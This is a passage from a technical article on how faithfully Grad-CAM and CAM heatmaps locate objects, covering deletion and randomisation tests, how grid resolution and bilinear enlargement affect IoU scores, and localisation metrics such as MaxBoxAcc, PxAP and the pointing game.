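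The ranking supports that, though CAM was run on a network with different final layers. But 0.254 is a weak correlation, so on an average photograph the order of the patches in the heatmap would help only a little in predicting which of them changed the score most.

Some of the disagreement may come from occlusion itself, because its result depends on the size and colour of the patch. Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. If a dog's face and coat are each enough for a high score, covering either one changes the score little, so occlusion ranks both low even though the network responds to both. Grad-CAM's ReLU adds another difference by setting all cells with a negative sum to zero, which removes their order. The low correlation is a reason to be cautious about individual cells, but it doesn't prove that the maps are wrong.

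### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no reference map. It replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. According to Draelos and Carin, Grad-CAM passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation and two other methods still produced convincing pictures with random weights.

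Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) repeated the test in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*. Their network recognises 38 hand signs, and its Grad-CAM maps peak on the signing hand. After they randomised the final layers and the last group of convolutional layers, the maps became almost uniform. The concentration on the hand therefore came from training, not simply from the outlines in the photograph.

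A method needs to pass this test, but passing shows little about whether it highlights the right individual cells. In the two-cell example, Grad-CAM would pass because randomizing the weights would change the average gradient and therefore the map. The trained network's map would still highlight the cell that lowered the score.

### Deletion tests with opposite results

A deletion test checks the location directly by removing pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and recording how the network's output changes. The two studies below plot the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed, from the intact image until none remain, and report the area under the curve, where lower is better. The area is 0.5 if the probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the whole test, or 0.05 if it falls in a straight line to 0 over the first tenth of the pixels. A network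 may lose confidence whichever pixels are removed, so the area means little unless it is compared with the same network's result when pixels are removed in random order.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) ran the test in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. Their main dataset consists of wafer maps, which are 64 × 64 pixel images that show which chips on a disc of silicon are defective. The classes are patterns of defects, such as a ring along the edge or a cluster in the centre, and one class has no pattern. They removed a pixel by setting it to zero, the value of the empty background. The table gives the areas for 198 test images.

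| Network | Grad-CAM order | Random order | RISE order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 |

Grad-CAM did practically no better than chance for the ResNet and slightly worse for the DenseNet. Removing the tenth of the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the ResNet's average probability by only 0.046.

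The last column shows that RISE ranked the pixels better than Grad-CAM did. RISE covers random parts of the image, here 4,000 times, and gives high values to the areas that were visible when the probability stayed high. Removing the highest-valued pixels first made the same networks lose confidence quickly, so they did depend on a limited set of pixels, which Grad-CAM failed to rank first. RISE has some advantage in this comparison because, like the test, it sets pixels to zero.

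Ahmed and Syfullah found the opposite with 200 photographs of hand signs. They replaced the removed pixels with a blurred version of the photograph. The area was 0.081 when they removed pixels in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 in random order. They also ran the test in reverse, starting from the blurred image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. The area was then 0.888 in Grad-CAM's order and 0.605 in random order.

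### What could explain the difference

The grids differ greatly in size. The last layer of the sign-language network has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to about half a percent of the photograph. For the wafer maps, Jia and colleagues give a final grid of only 2 × 2 cells for Swin-Tiny. A standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 would also reduce a 64-pixel image to 2 × 2. A four-cell map can rank the quarters of a wafer but cannot separate a ring of defects from the chips inside it.

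Jia and colleagues describe heatmaps that fit this. The ResNet's heatmaps had nearly the same red area in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and the DenseNet's usually had one in a lower corner. The correlation between the heatmap and the position of the defective chips was close to zero for both models (0.037 and 0.015).

Averaging gradients probably did not cause the ResNet's poor result. If the network kept the standard ending with global average pooling, its Grad-CAM map correctly showed which cells the model used. The map could still be of little use for choosing pixels, because each cell's receptive field was larger than the entire wafer map. Neither of the exact results applies to the sign-language network, because it combines average and maximum pooling and has two more hidden layers before the output. Its maps still identified pixels on which the output depended.

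Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a small vision transformer with a grid of 16 × 16 patches, and the area was 0.492, against 0.480 for random order. This result is weak evidence against the grid as an explanation, because they used the output of the last block, where the gradients of a standard vision transformer's patch tokens are zero. Zero gradients produce a blank map, which ranks the pixels arbitrarily however fine its grid is. The one example map in the paper is blank.

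The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the area rose from 0.486 to 0.559 for the ResNet and from 0.440 to 0.700 for Swin-Tiny. The vision transformer had been far ahead with a different explanation method, attention rollout, which follows the attention between patches through all the layers. With blurring, its area rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and the ResNet with Grad-CAM moved into first place. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the network to recognise. They report no result for blurring pixels in random order, so we don't know whether Grad-CAM would have beaten chance there.

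Grad-CAM did much better in the second experiment, on 256 × 256 pixel photographs of industrial products. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and only had to separate defective products from sound ones. For the ResNet, the area was 0.413 with Grad-CAM and 0.886 with RISE. A larger image gives a finer final grid, which may have helped, but the task, the training and the type of image also changed. Black pixels on a product may also look like damage and keep the probability of "defective" high, which would make the test hard to interpret for any method. This experiment also has no comparison with random order.

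Random order may also be too weak a baseline for the sign-language photographs. The photographers framed the signing hand, while random order removes many pixels of walls and furniture early on. Even a fixed map that always favoured the middle of the picture might do better. A stricter control would rank each photograph's pixels by the heatmap of a different photograph. If that worked almost as well, the test would mostly have measured where hands tend to be. Neither study includes such a control.

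In the sign-language study, the Grad-CAM++ maps were tightly confined to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. The smaller maps were less faithful, with a deletion area of 0.110 against 0.081 and a restoration area of 0.774 against 0.888. Ahmed and Syfullah also used each map as a mask, so that the network mainly saw the highlighted part. The probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 97.40% with Grad-CAM++ and 53.71% with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the network gathers evidence from the entire hand and that the tighter maps leave out some of that evidence.

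The masking result favours Grad-CAM partly because its larger region leaves more of the photograph visible. The deletion and restoration tests do not have this bias, since they remove or restore the same number of pixels for both methods. For this network, the map limited to the fingers, the most distinctive part of the object, showed less accurately what the network used.

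## How resolution and rescaling change the comparison with a human mask

A heatmap can correctly show which cells a network used and still be too coarse to follow a dog's outline. In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, each cell of a 7 × 7 heatmap covers 32 × 32 pixels, and each cell of a 14 × 14 heatmap covers 16 × 16. The human mask has a separate value for each of the 50,176 pixels. To compare the two, researchers have to enlarge the heatmap or shrink the mask, and how they do this can change the score considerably.

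### The best match from whole cells

Suppose a square object measures 48 × 48 pixels and its upper left corner lies on the corner of a cell in the 7 × 7 grid. It fills one cell, half of two others and a quarter of a fourth. The table shows what happens if the highlighted region consists of whole cells.

| Highlighted cells | Object pixels | Background pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full cell | 1,024 | 0 | 0.44 |
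| The full cell and one half-filled cell | 1,536 | 512 | 0.55 |
| The full cell and both half-filled cells | 2,048 | 1,024 | 0.62 |
| All four | 2,304 | 1,792 | 0.56 |

Suppose the human mask of an object covers a 3 × 3 block of cells on a 14 × 14 grid. A heatmap at that resolution can match the mask exactly, for an intersection over union (IoU) of 1. On a 7 × 7 grid, where each cell is twice as wide and twice as tall, no choice of cells gives an IoU above 0.62 for the same object.

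The object's position matters as well as its size. If the object is centred on one of the large cells, it fills that cell and extends eight pixels beyond it on every side. The best choice is then the central cell alone, with an IoU of 0.44. The 14 × 14 grid no longer fits the object exactly, and its best IoU is 0.62.

Zhang, Ou and Choi (2026), in *What Survives Label Downsampling?*, prove a general rule for finding this ceiling. For each cell, divide the number of object pixels by the number of background pixels, then add cells in descending order of this ratio until the IoU stops rising. A cell improves the result only if its ratio is higher than the best IoU. In the first example the ratio is 1 for the half-filled cells and 1/3 for the quarter-filled one, so the best region includes only the half-filled cells of these.

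The rule also implies that an object no larger than half a cell can never exceed an IoU of 0.5. On the 7 × 7 grid, half a cell is 512 pixels, and a ball of 22 × 22 pixels covers 484. Highlighting even one cell makes the combined area of the ball and the highlighted region at least 1,024 pixels, so a study that requires an IoU above 0.5 will count the ball as missed whichever cells the map highlights.

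### Shrinking the mask to the grid

The alternative is to reduce the mask to 7 × 7 cells and compare it with the heatmap there. Someone then has to decide when a partly filled cell counts as object. Suppose the heatmap highlights only the full cell of the 48 × 48 object:

- If any overlap counts, the reduced mask has four cells and the IoU is 1/4.
- If a cell must be at least half filled, the mask has three cells and the IoU is 1/3.
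- If a cell must be more than half filled, the mask has one cell and the IoU is 1.

The network, the heatmap and the object are the same in all three cases. With the original mask, the IoU was 0.44. More than half of the object's pixels lie outside the highlighted cell, so a perfect score on the reduced grid does not mean that the heatmap covers the object.

Software often makes this decision without the user noticing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the default nearest-neighbour setting in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, takes pixels at a regular interval, which here means the upper left pixel of each cell. All four of these pixels lie on the object, so the reduced mask has four cells. The "nearest-exact" setting instead takes a pixel next to the centre of each cell, and the mask then has one cell. Rotating the photograph by 180 degrees swaps the two results. The choice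 of pixel makes such a large difference here because this is a borderline case, with the object's edges running through the centres of cells.

Small objects can disappear when a mask is reduced to a coarser grid. Zhang and colleagues reduced the annotations of 1,000 photographs from COCO, another large annotated collection, to cells of 8 × 8 pixels. They were preparing labels for training segmentation networks, but the geometry is the same as when a mask is reduced for comparison with a heatmap. Of 25,963 annotated regions, 9,207 vanished when each cell took the label that covered most of it, and 8,498 vanished under PyTorch's default method. Most were smaller than a cell, but 195 of those lost under the first method and 176 under the second were at least as large as one. If the only object in a photograph vanishes, its coverage is undefined because the reduced mask has no cells to cover.

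Keeping the mask at full resolution and enlarging the heatmap avoids these problems and is the common practice. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), for example, enlarges its Grad-CAM maps to the size of the input image with bilinear interpolation.

### What bilinear enlargement adds

The simplest way to enlarge a map is nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives every pixel the value of the cell it lies in and so produces a grid of uniform squares. Bilinear interpolation places each cell's value at the centre of its square and calculates the pixels in between by blending the four nearest values. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) notes that nearest-neighbour maps are closer to the network's discrete computation, while bilinear maps look smoother and may be easier to interpret. Most Grad-CAM software uses bilinear interpolation by default.

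Blending changes the size of the highlighted region. Suppose one cell has the value 1 and all its neighbours are 0. At a horizontal distance $x$ and a vertical distance $y$ from the cell's centre, both measured in cell widths and less than 1, the enlarged map has the value

$$v(x,y) = (1-|x|)(1-|y|)$$

At a threshold $t$, the highlighted area, measured in cells, is

$$4\,(1 - t + t \ln t)$$

If a Grad-CAM map has a single nonzero cell, away from the edge, bilinear enlargement spreads it into a region whose area depends on the threshold. The region covers about 2.3 cells at a threshold of 15% of the maximum and about 0.6 at 50%. It covers one cell only at a threshold of about 38%. With nearest-neighbour enlargement, the area is exactly one cell at every threshold.

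At the 15% threshold, more than half of the highlighted region lies in neighbouring cells whose own value is zero. The enlargement colours them only because they are next to an active cell. This may improve or worsen the match with the mask, depending on what those cells contain. The results below are for the 48 × 48 object with only its full cell active.

| Enlargement | Threshold | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
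|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | any | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Bilinear | 15% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Bilinear | 50% | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The IoU is twice as high at the 15% threshold as at 50%, although the map has only one active cell in both cases. The extra coverage at 15% is not evidence that the network used more of the object.

The ceilings for whole cells don't apply directly to heatmaps enlarged by bilinear interpolation. The edge of a highlighted region can pass through a cell, so the region can be smaller than a cell, and several active cells can produce a curved outline. The outline still comes from the same 49 values. It can fit the object by chance or because the object is rounded, but cannot follow a leg or tail narrower than a cell.

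### Alignment and cropping

Bilinear interpolation also needs a convention for where the map's values lie in the image. The convention described above centres the seven columns of a 7 × 7 map 16, 48, 80, 112, 144, 176 and 208 pixels from the left edge. The alternative puts the first and last columns on the outermost pixels and spaces the others evenly between them, about 37 pixels apart. PyTorch offers both and calls the second `align_corners`.

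Switching to the second convention moves a peak in the first column about 16 pixels to the left, or half a cell. A peak in the second column moves about 10 pixels, and one in the middle column stays where it is. Each peak also becomes about 16% wider and taller, so its area grows by about 35%. Near the edge of a photograph, these changes can affect whether the map appears to highlight a dog's ear or the wall behind it.

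The cell-centre convention does not suit every network exactly. In a standard ResNet, each cell's receptive field is centred near the upper left corner of its square because of how the filters step across the image, so even a correctly enlarged map can be shifted by about half a cell.

Cropping can cause larger errors. Before classifying a photograph, many programs resize it to 256 × 256 pixels and crop it to 224 × 224, usually at the center. The crop keeps (224/256)² of the area, or about 77%. Belharbi and colleagues used these two sizes in training, with the crop at a random position. If a dog fills the photograph and the researcher compares the map with the uncropped mask, even a perfect map has a coverage of only 0.77, because the network received only the cropped part.

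Stretching the map over the uncropped photograph would make each cell 14% too wide and too tall, and would put a feature at the edge of the crop 16 pixels out of place. Other programs shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crop it, which keeps only about 57% of a 500 × 375 pixel photograph.

The mask therefore has to be resized and cropped exactly as the image was, including any random crop position. It should be resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation, because blending would create pixels that are neither object nor background. To get a result for the original photograph, the researcher can instead place the map back at the position of the crop and leave out the area the network did not see.

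### What finer grids achieve

If coarseness were the main reason for partial maps, a finer grid should improve them greatly. Zhou and colleagues found that GoogLeNet's top-5 localisation error on ImageNet was 49.34% with its usual 7 × 7 grid and 43.00% with a 14 × 14 grid. The changed layers and extra training mentioned earlier may explain part of the difference.

Results from the other networks in the study also support an effect of resolution. The error includes misclassified images, but dividing the share of objects located by the share of images classified correctly adjusts for this. The 7 × 7 GoogLeNet drew an acceptable box for about 57% of the images it classified correctly, and the 14 × 14 version for about 66%. The share was between 62% and 65% for the versions of AlexNet and VGG, which had grids of 13 × 13 or 14 × 14. But these networks also had new layers, and the images a less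 accurate network classifies correctly may be mainly those in which the object is easy to locate.

The earlier layers of an unchanged network already have a finer grid. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, computed Grad-CAM after each of the five stages of a VGG-16 and compared the maps with masks from PASCAL VOC. The last and coarsest stage had the highest mean IoU, at 25.31%. The fourth reached 14.03%, and the first, which has the finest grid, reached 10.13%. Adding up the maps from all five stages gave 21.57%, less than the last stage alone.

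Moving to an earlier layer changes the type of feature as well as the grid. *MalariAI* (2026) partly separates the two effects. Its classifier takes 64 × 64 pixel images of single blood cells, and its last layer has a grid of only about 2 × 2. Grad-CAM++ maps from that layer were not usefully better than chance at concentrating on the cell. Two earlier layers both had 4 × 4 grids, but only the deeper one beat chance by more than a trivial margin. A finer grid helped only when the features were also informative about the class.

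Dong and colleagues improved the combined map by removing all negative gradients and the weakest fifth of the positive ones. On PASCAL VOC, this raised the mean IoU to 28.34%. Coverage was 49% and precision was 43%, compared with 42% and 41% for ordinary Grad-CAM at the last stage. The gain was larger for photographs of surface defects on industrial products, where the mean IoU rose from 25.73% to 35.37%. Coverage of the defects fell from 78% to 72%, but precision rose from 28% to 41%. The combined map matched the defects better mainly because it highlighted less of the area around them. Ordinary Grad-CAM had highlighted too much, which is the opposite of the problem with the dog.

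### A finer grid that made localisation worse

Another approach is to add a decoder, which turns the last coarse layer back into a finer grid before the network classifies the image. Segmentation networks have such decoders. In *High Resolution Weakly Supervised Localization Architectures for Medical Images*, Preechakul, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2020) tested whether these networks produce better heatmaps for chest X-rays. They trained three segmentation designs with only image-level labels and checked how often the highest point of the map fell inside a box drawn by a human. For comparison, they used a ResNet-50 without a decoder, whose grid had 8 × 8 cells for an X-ray of 256 × 256 pixels.

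| Network | Original design | After modification |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 0.45 | – |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| PAN | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| FPN | 0.08 | 0.52 |

All three designs had finer maps than the plain ResNet but located the abnormalities less often. Preechakul and colleagues traced the problem in the first two to global average pooling inside the decoder. This step feeds an average over the whole image back into every cell, so the network can classify correctly without keeping the evidence in its original place. (Pooling at the very end, as in CAM, doesn't have this effect on the map.) Removing the step produced the figures in the last column. For FPN, they replaced group normalisation with batch normalisation, another method of rescaling activations. This helped greatly, but they could not explain why.

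The paper's own network, PYLON, is based on PAN without the pooling and reached an accuracy of 0.62. It enlarges the grid in three steps. Accuracy was 0.53 with one step and 0.60 with two, so a finer grid did help once the decoder preserved positions.

The benefit depended strongly on the type of abnormality. Nodules, small rounded spots in the lung, cover on average much less than 1% of the X-ray, while a single cell of an 8 × 8 grid covers 1.6%. For nodules, accuracy rose from 0.07 with the plain ResNet to 0.46 with PYLON. For pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. Coarseness was evidently a large part of the problem for nodules, but not for pneumothorax. The measure uses only the map's highest point, so it doesn't show how much of an abnormality the map covered.

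### Adding detail after the network has run

Retraining the network is not always possible, and it can be undesirable because the heatmap is supposed to explain the existing network. Several recent methods leave the classifier unchanged and try to recover detail from its coarse features.

*FeatUp* (2024) uses the fact that moving a photograph by a few pixels also moves the object relative to the cells. A cell that was half filled might now be a quarter filled, and the change in its activations helps locate the edge. The method runs the network on many slightly shifted, cropped, enlarged and mirrored copies of an image, then looks for a single fine feature map that reproduces all the coarse ones when reduced in the same way. Augmented Grad-CAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, uses a similar idea to combine the finished heatmaps of several transformed copies.

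*FeatUp* enlarges the features of a vision transformer from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 before computing the map. It scores the maps by average drop, the loss of confidence when the network is given only the highlighted part of the image, so lower is better. The score was 10.69 with the original grid, 10.24 with bilinear enlargement and 8.84 with the best version of *FeatUp*. Two simpler ways of getting a finer grid raised the score, to 13.66 when the network processed a larger image and to 11.48 when it cut the image into overlapping patches.

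These differences are weak evidence about faithfulness. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that a map highlighting the entire image gets the best possible average drop, because it hides none of the image. They tested several measures on artificial images in which only a coloured shape identified the class, and average drop agreed least with the correct maps.

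Learned methods can also change the features they are meant to enlarge. *JAFAR* (2025) shows sharper Grad-CAM maps from enlarged transformer features, but two of the methods it compares failed to produce meaningful maps. *AnyUp* (2025) finds that *FeatUp* smooths object boundaries too much, and that LoftUp shifts the features so far that a segmentation layer trained on the original ones makes mistakes. A sharp map made from altered features may follow the edges in the photograph well without reflecting what the classifier computed. *AnchorUp* (Horikawa, Toida and colleagues, 2026) reports that bilinear interpolation already reproduces the smooth parts of a fine feature map, and that it did about as well as several learned methods in recent benchmarks.

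F-CAM, the decoder that Belharbi and colleagues trained to produce full-resolution maps, had much larger gains. It raised plain CAM's average score on OpenImages across three networks from 57.5% to 70.6%. But the original maps in this experiment were already 28 × 28, with cells of only 8 × 8 pixels. Training the decoder on the map's strongest and weakest pixels alone raised the score to 64.1%. Making the edges follow the image's colours raised it to 67.3%, and also favouring large regions raised it to 70.6%. About half of the gain therefore came from assumptions about what objects look like, not from the classifier.

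RefineCAM, the method Domeniconi and colleagues propose, enlarges the maps from several layers to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel, without adding such assumptions. A pixel stays bright only if every layer gives it a high value, so the result combines the fine detail of the early layers with the class evidence of the later ones. On a score that combines a removal test with the stability and small size of the map, CAM methods refined in this way scored highest on three of four networks. On the fourth, VGG-11, only DeepLift, which is not a CAM method, scored higher. On Swin-Tiny, the refinement raised the score of Score-CAM from 0.41 to 0.50 but lowered that of Grad-CAM++ from 0.15 to 0.07.

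Multiplication can also make a partial map cover even less of the object. If a dog's head has the value 1 in three layers and its torso has 0.5, the product is 1 for the head and 0.125 for the torso. A 15% threshold includes the torso in each separate map but excludes it from the product. Domeniconi and colleagues state that RefineCAM cannot recover regions the original maps left out.

### Separating coarseness from missing evidence

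The most direct way to measure the effect of coarseness is to use the human mask itself as a perfect heatmap. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) does this with masks from PASCAL, shrinking each one by a given factor, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. Any mismatch comes entirely from the coarser grid, since no classifier is involved.

| Cell size in pixels | Mean IoU |
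|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 50.9 |
| 64 × 64 | 73.3 |
| 32 × 32 | 86.1 |
| 16 × 16 | 92.8 |
| 8 × 8 | 96.4 |

PASCAL photographs are often about 500 × 375 pixels. Stretching a 7 × 7 grid over one gives cells of about 71 × 54 pixels, so the IoU ceiling should be near the 73% in the second row. For a 14 × 14 grid, it should be near 86%. In the comparison by Cai and Abhayaratne, plain CAM reached a mean IoU of about 47% on PASCAL even at its best threshold, which is 53 points below a perfect score. Coarseness could account for about half of that gap with a 7 × 7 grid and about a quarter with a 14 × 14 grid. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different sets of photographs and the losses do not simply add up.

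Belharbi and colleagues, who ran the same kind of simulation on OpenImages, call low resolution a major bottleneck, while *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* concludes that "recognition and not resolution is the bottleneck". The simulations alone cannot show which view is right, since they give only the best score a grid allows. But plain CAM scored 57.5% in the experiments by Belharbi and colleagues with cells of 8 × 8 pixels, while the table gives 96.4% as the best possible score for cells of that size. The two measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the cells' values were a bigger problem than their size.

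How much of the mismatch comes from the coarse grid varies by object. The grid alone can prevent an acceptable match for a ball smaller than half a cell, but it mainly affects the outline of a large dog. Suppose the dog exactly fills a block of five by three cells, and the map highlights only two of them, over the head. Coverage and IoU are both 2/15, or 0.13. None of this shortfall comes from the grid, because highlighting the other 13 cells as well would have matched the dog perfectly. They were left out because their values were too low. A finer grid could show the head more precisely, but the body would stay dark unless its values also increased.

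## What a score against a human segmentation measures

A heatmap can pass one localisation test and fail another. Suppose again that a dog exactly fills a block of cells five wide and three high, here on a 7 × 7 grid. The table shows three possible highlighted regions. Box IoU compares the upright rectangle around the highlighted region with the one around the dog.

| Highlighted region | Coverage | Precision | IoU | Box IoU | Highest point |
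|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells on the head | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | on the dog |
| Seven cells along the back and one leg | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 | on the dog |
| The dog and ten cells of lawn | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | on the lawn |

The region that includes the lawn has the highest IoU, the region covering the back and leg gives a perfect bounding box, and the head is enough to pass a test based only on the heatmap's highest point. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used and how they chose the threshold.

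### What each measure rewards

IoU depends on precision $P$ and coverage $R$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/P + 1/R - 1}$$

It can never be higher than the lower of the two, so a high IoU guarantees that both are high.

Box accuracy is the percentage of images in which the predicted box and the human-drawn box reach a required IoU, usually 0.5. A box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as much as a perfect one, while 0.49 counts as a miss. The outermost highlighted cells determine the box, so the seven cells along the dog's back and leg pass even though they cover less than half of the dog.

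The result also depends on the heatmap threshold. Choe and colleagues therefore introduced MaxBoxAcc, which tries many thresholds, applying each to every test image, and reports the box accuracy at the best one. A later version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for required IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also uses every separate piece of the highlighted region instead of only the largest.

For datasets with pixel masks, Choe and colleagues use pixel average precision, or PxAP. They lower the threshold step by step and calculate precision and coverage at each step $l$, counting the pixels of all test images together:

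$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l P_l\,(R_l - R_{l-1})$$

PxAP is high if object pixels have higher values than background pixels, however small the difference. In the earlier nine-cell example, precision stays at 1 until the whole dog is covered, so PxAP for that image is 1, even though a viewer would see red only on the head. PxAP pools pixels across images, so a dog of 20,000 pixels counts as much as twenty dogs of 1,000 pixels each.

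The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies anywhere on an object of the right class. It does not measure how much of the object the map covers, so a map that highlights only an animal's head always passes. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, report that the highest point of a classifier's CAM fell inside the human-drawn box in 98.0% of bird photographs and 89.0% of ImageNet photographs.

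Selvaraju and colleagues criticised the pointing game for measuring only precision and added a test of recall. In their version, described earlier, a method also has to reject classes that are absent from the picture, and Grad-CAM scored 70.58%. Recall here means finding the right classes, so this version doesn't reward covering more of an object either.

### Published scores and their thresholds

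Using a threshold of 15% of the maximum, Selvaraju and colleagues report a top-1 localisation error on ImageNet of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, slightly lower than CAM's 57.20%. This measure also counts misclassified images as errors.

Grad-CAM had more complete successes than CAM because its network misclassified fewer images. Grad-CAM used the original VGG-16, which misclassified 30.38% of the images, while CAM needed a modified and retrained version that misclassified 33.40%. Among correctly classified images, the boxes were acceptable for about 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM, although the two networks did not classify exactly the same images correctly.

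Draelos and Carin used pixel masks from PASCAL VOC and chose the best threshold separately for each method, class and network. With their ResNet-34 variant, Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. With their DenseNet-121 variant, the figures were 29.4% and 28.9%.

A heatmap can score poorly even at the threshold that best matches the human mask. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) studied a network that distinguishes three types of brain tumour in MRI scans and classified 96% of the test scans correctly. For every scan, they compared the heatmap with the human mask at a range of thresholds and kept the best match. The mean IoU was only 0.157 for Grad-CAM and 0.259 for Grad-CAM++.

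These scores are optimistic estimates of how well the maps would outline a tumour in a new patient, because the threshold was chosen using the mask, which a new patient would not have. The network was also trained on the masks, through a second output that outlined the tumour. On the other hand, every threshold tested kept at least about 3% of the image, which by itself limits IoU to about one third for a tumour that fills 1%.

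Nguezet and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch mainly to the coarse heatmaps. The network may also have used tissue outside the tumour. Pituitary tumours grow in a particular place, for example, so the surrounding anatomy could help identify them. The IoU does not show how much each cause contributed.

### Why image labels do not determine the object's outline

Choe and colleagues argue that locating objects from image labels alone is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the available information does not determine the answer. They treat a photograph as a collection of patches, each showing one kind of thing, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. An ideal classifier would give each patch the exact probability that a photograph containing it is labelled "duck". Applying a threshold to these probabilities gives the duck's outline only if every kind of duck patch has a higher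 probability than every kind of background patch.

Suppose the training photographs contain 1,000 patches of water, 800 of them in pictures of ducks. They also contain 100 patches of webbed feet, half on ducks and half on geese. The probability of "duck" is then 0.8 for water and 0.5 for feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

The probabilities of 0.8 for water and 0.5 for feet are already correct for these photographs, so different data would help but a better classifier would not. Adding 1,000 patches of water from pictures without ducks would lower the probability for water to 0.4, and a threshold of 0.45 would then separate it from the feet. Adding 200 patches of duck feet instead would also be enough, because the probability for feet would rise to 0.83, above the 0.8 for water. Choe and colleagues propose both remedies.

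The problem arises when part of the object also appears with other classes and something in the background rarely does. It isn't enough that duck photographs show more water than feet. If only ducks had webbed feet, a patch showing them would mean a duck with probability 1, however rarely such patches appeared. The argument also applies to a sled dog's legs and the snow around it, because many dog breeds have similar legs.

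### Choosing settings with annotated images

Choe and colleagues found that researchers had chosen thresholds and other settings for weakly supervised methods by looking at sample maps, searching a range of values, or checking results on the test set. Published localization accuracy on the bird images, counting only cases where the class was also correct, had risen from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for the best later method.

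In their own comparison of CAM with five later methods, the shared set of annotated images had ten per class for ImageNet and about five for birds. Choe and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best on those images. The average over three networks and three datasets was 63.8 for CAM and between 62.7 and 64.0 for the others. (The average combines MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and the birds with PxAP for OpenImages.)

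They had also used the annotated images to choose when in training to evaluate each network. They later decided this was a mistake, because localisation scores fluctuate early in training and the highest one is partly luck. When they evaluated the networks at the end of training and scored the boxes with MaxBoxAccV2, CAM averaged 61.2 and the five other methods averaged between 59.2 and 60.9.

A network can score well on localisation and still classify poorly. In the original comparison, the VGG network chosen for its CAM results on birds located 71.1% of them but named only 26.8% correctly. Its maps matched the birds' boxes fairly well before it had learned to tell most of the species apart.

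Choe and colleagues also included two reference points. One was a round blob in the centre of every image, which involves no network. The other was a network trained directly on the annotated images that the other methods used only to choose settings. The table gives the original comparison's averages over three networks, with MaxBoxAcc for the first two datasets and PxAP for OpenImages.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
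|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Trained on annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

With the best threshold, the same box in the middle of every photograph was good enough for more than half of the ImageNet images, and CAM scored only 11 points higher. Much of a typical box score therefore comes from photographers putting large objects near the centre.

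Training on the annotated images gave the best results on all three datasets. For the birds, one or two annotated images per species were enough to beat CAM, while ImageNet needed eight to ten per class. Choe and colleagues conclude that researchers who have such images should probably train with them instead of using them to choose settings.

### Progress since 2020

Newer methods do much better on birds. Murtaza and colleagues compared eight methods, including several designed for vision transformers. When they used human boxes from the test set to choose both the trained network and the threshold, TS-CAM, a transformer method, located 90.19% of the birds, compared with 70.40% for CAM. The scores on ImageNet were much closer, at 66.75% for TS-CAM and 64.06% for CAM. SAT, a newer transformer method, reached 92.14% on the birds and 70.12% on ImageNet.

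The methods also ran on different networks. CAM used a ResNet-50, while TS-CAM and SAT used a transformer called DeiT-S. Yasuki and Taki found that plain CAM located 91.0% of the birds when run on RepLKNet, which suggests that the network matters a great deal. SCM, another method for DeiT-S, located 91.56% of the birds but only 61.76% of the ImageNet objects, fewer than CAM did.

The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. On the birds, TS-CAM beat CAM by 20 points in box accuracy but by only 13 points in average IoU (69.78% against 56.71%). The measure even affects which dataset CAM does better on. Its average IoU was slightly lower on the birds than on ImageNet (56.71% against 57.89%), but a larger share of its bird boxes met the 0.5 IoU requirement (70.40% against 64.06%). Murtaza and colleagues recommend reporting the average IoU, because box accuracy doesn't show how far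 each box falls above or below the threshold.

They object mainly that the protocol of Choe and colleagues still uses human boxes, which someone with only image labels would not have. They therefore also chose each network by its classification accuracy and set the threshold automatically with Otsu's method, which splits a map's values into a high group and a low group so that the values within each group vary as little as possible. The table compares these results with those in the columns marked "boxes", for which they chose the network using boxes on separate images and the threshold using boxes on the test images.

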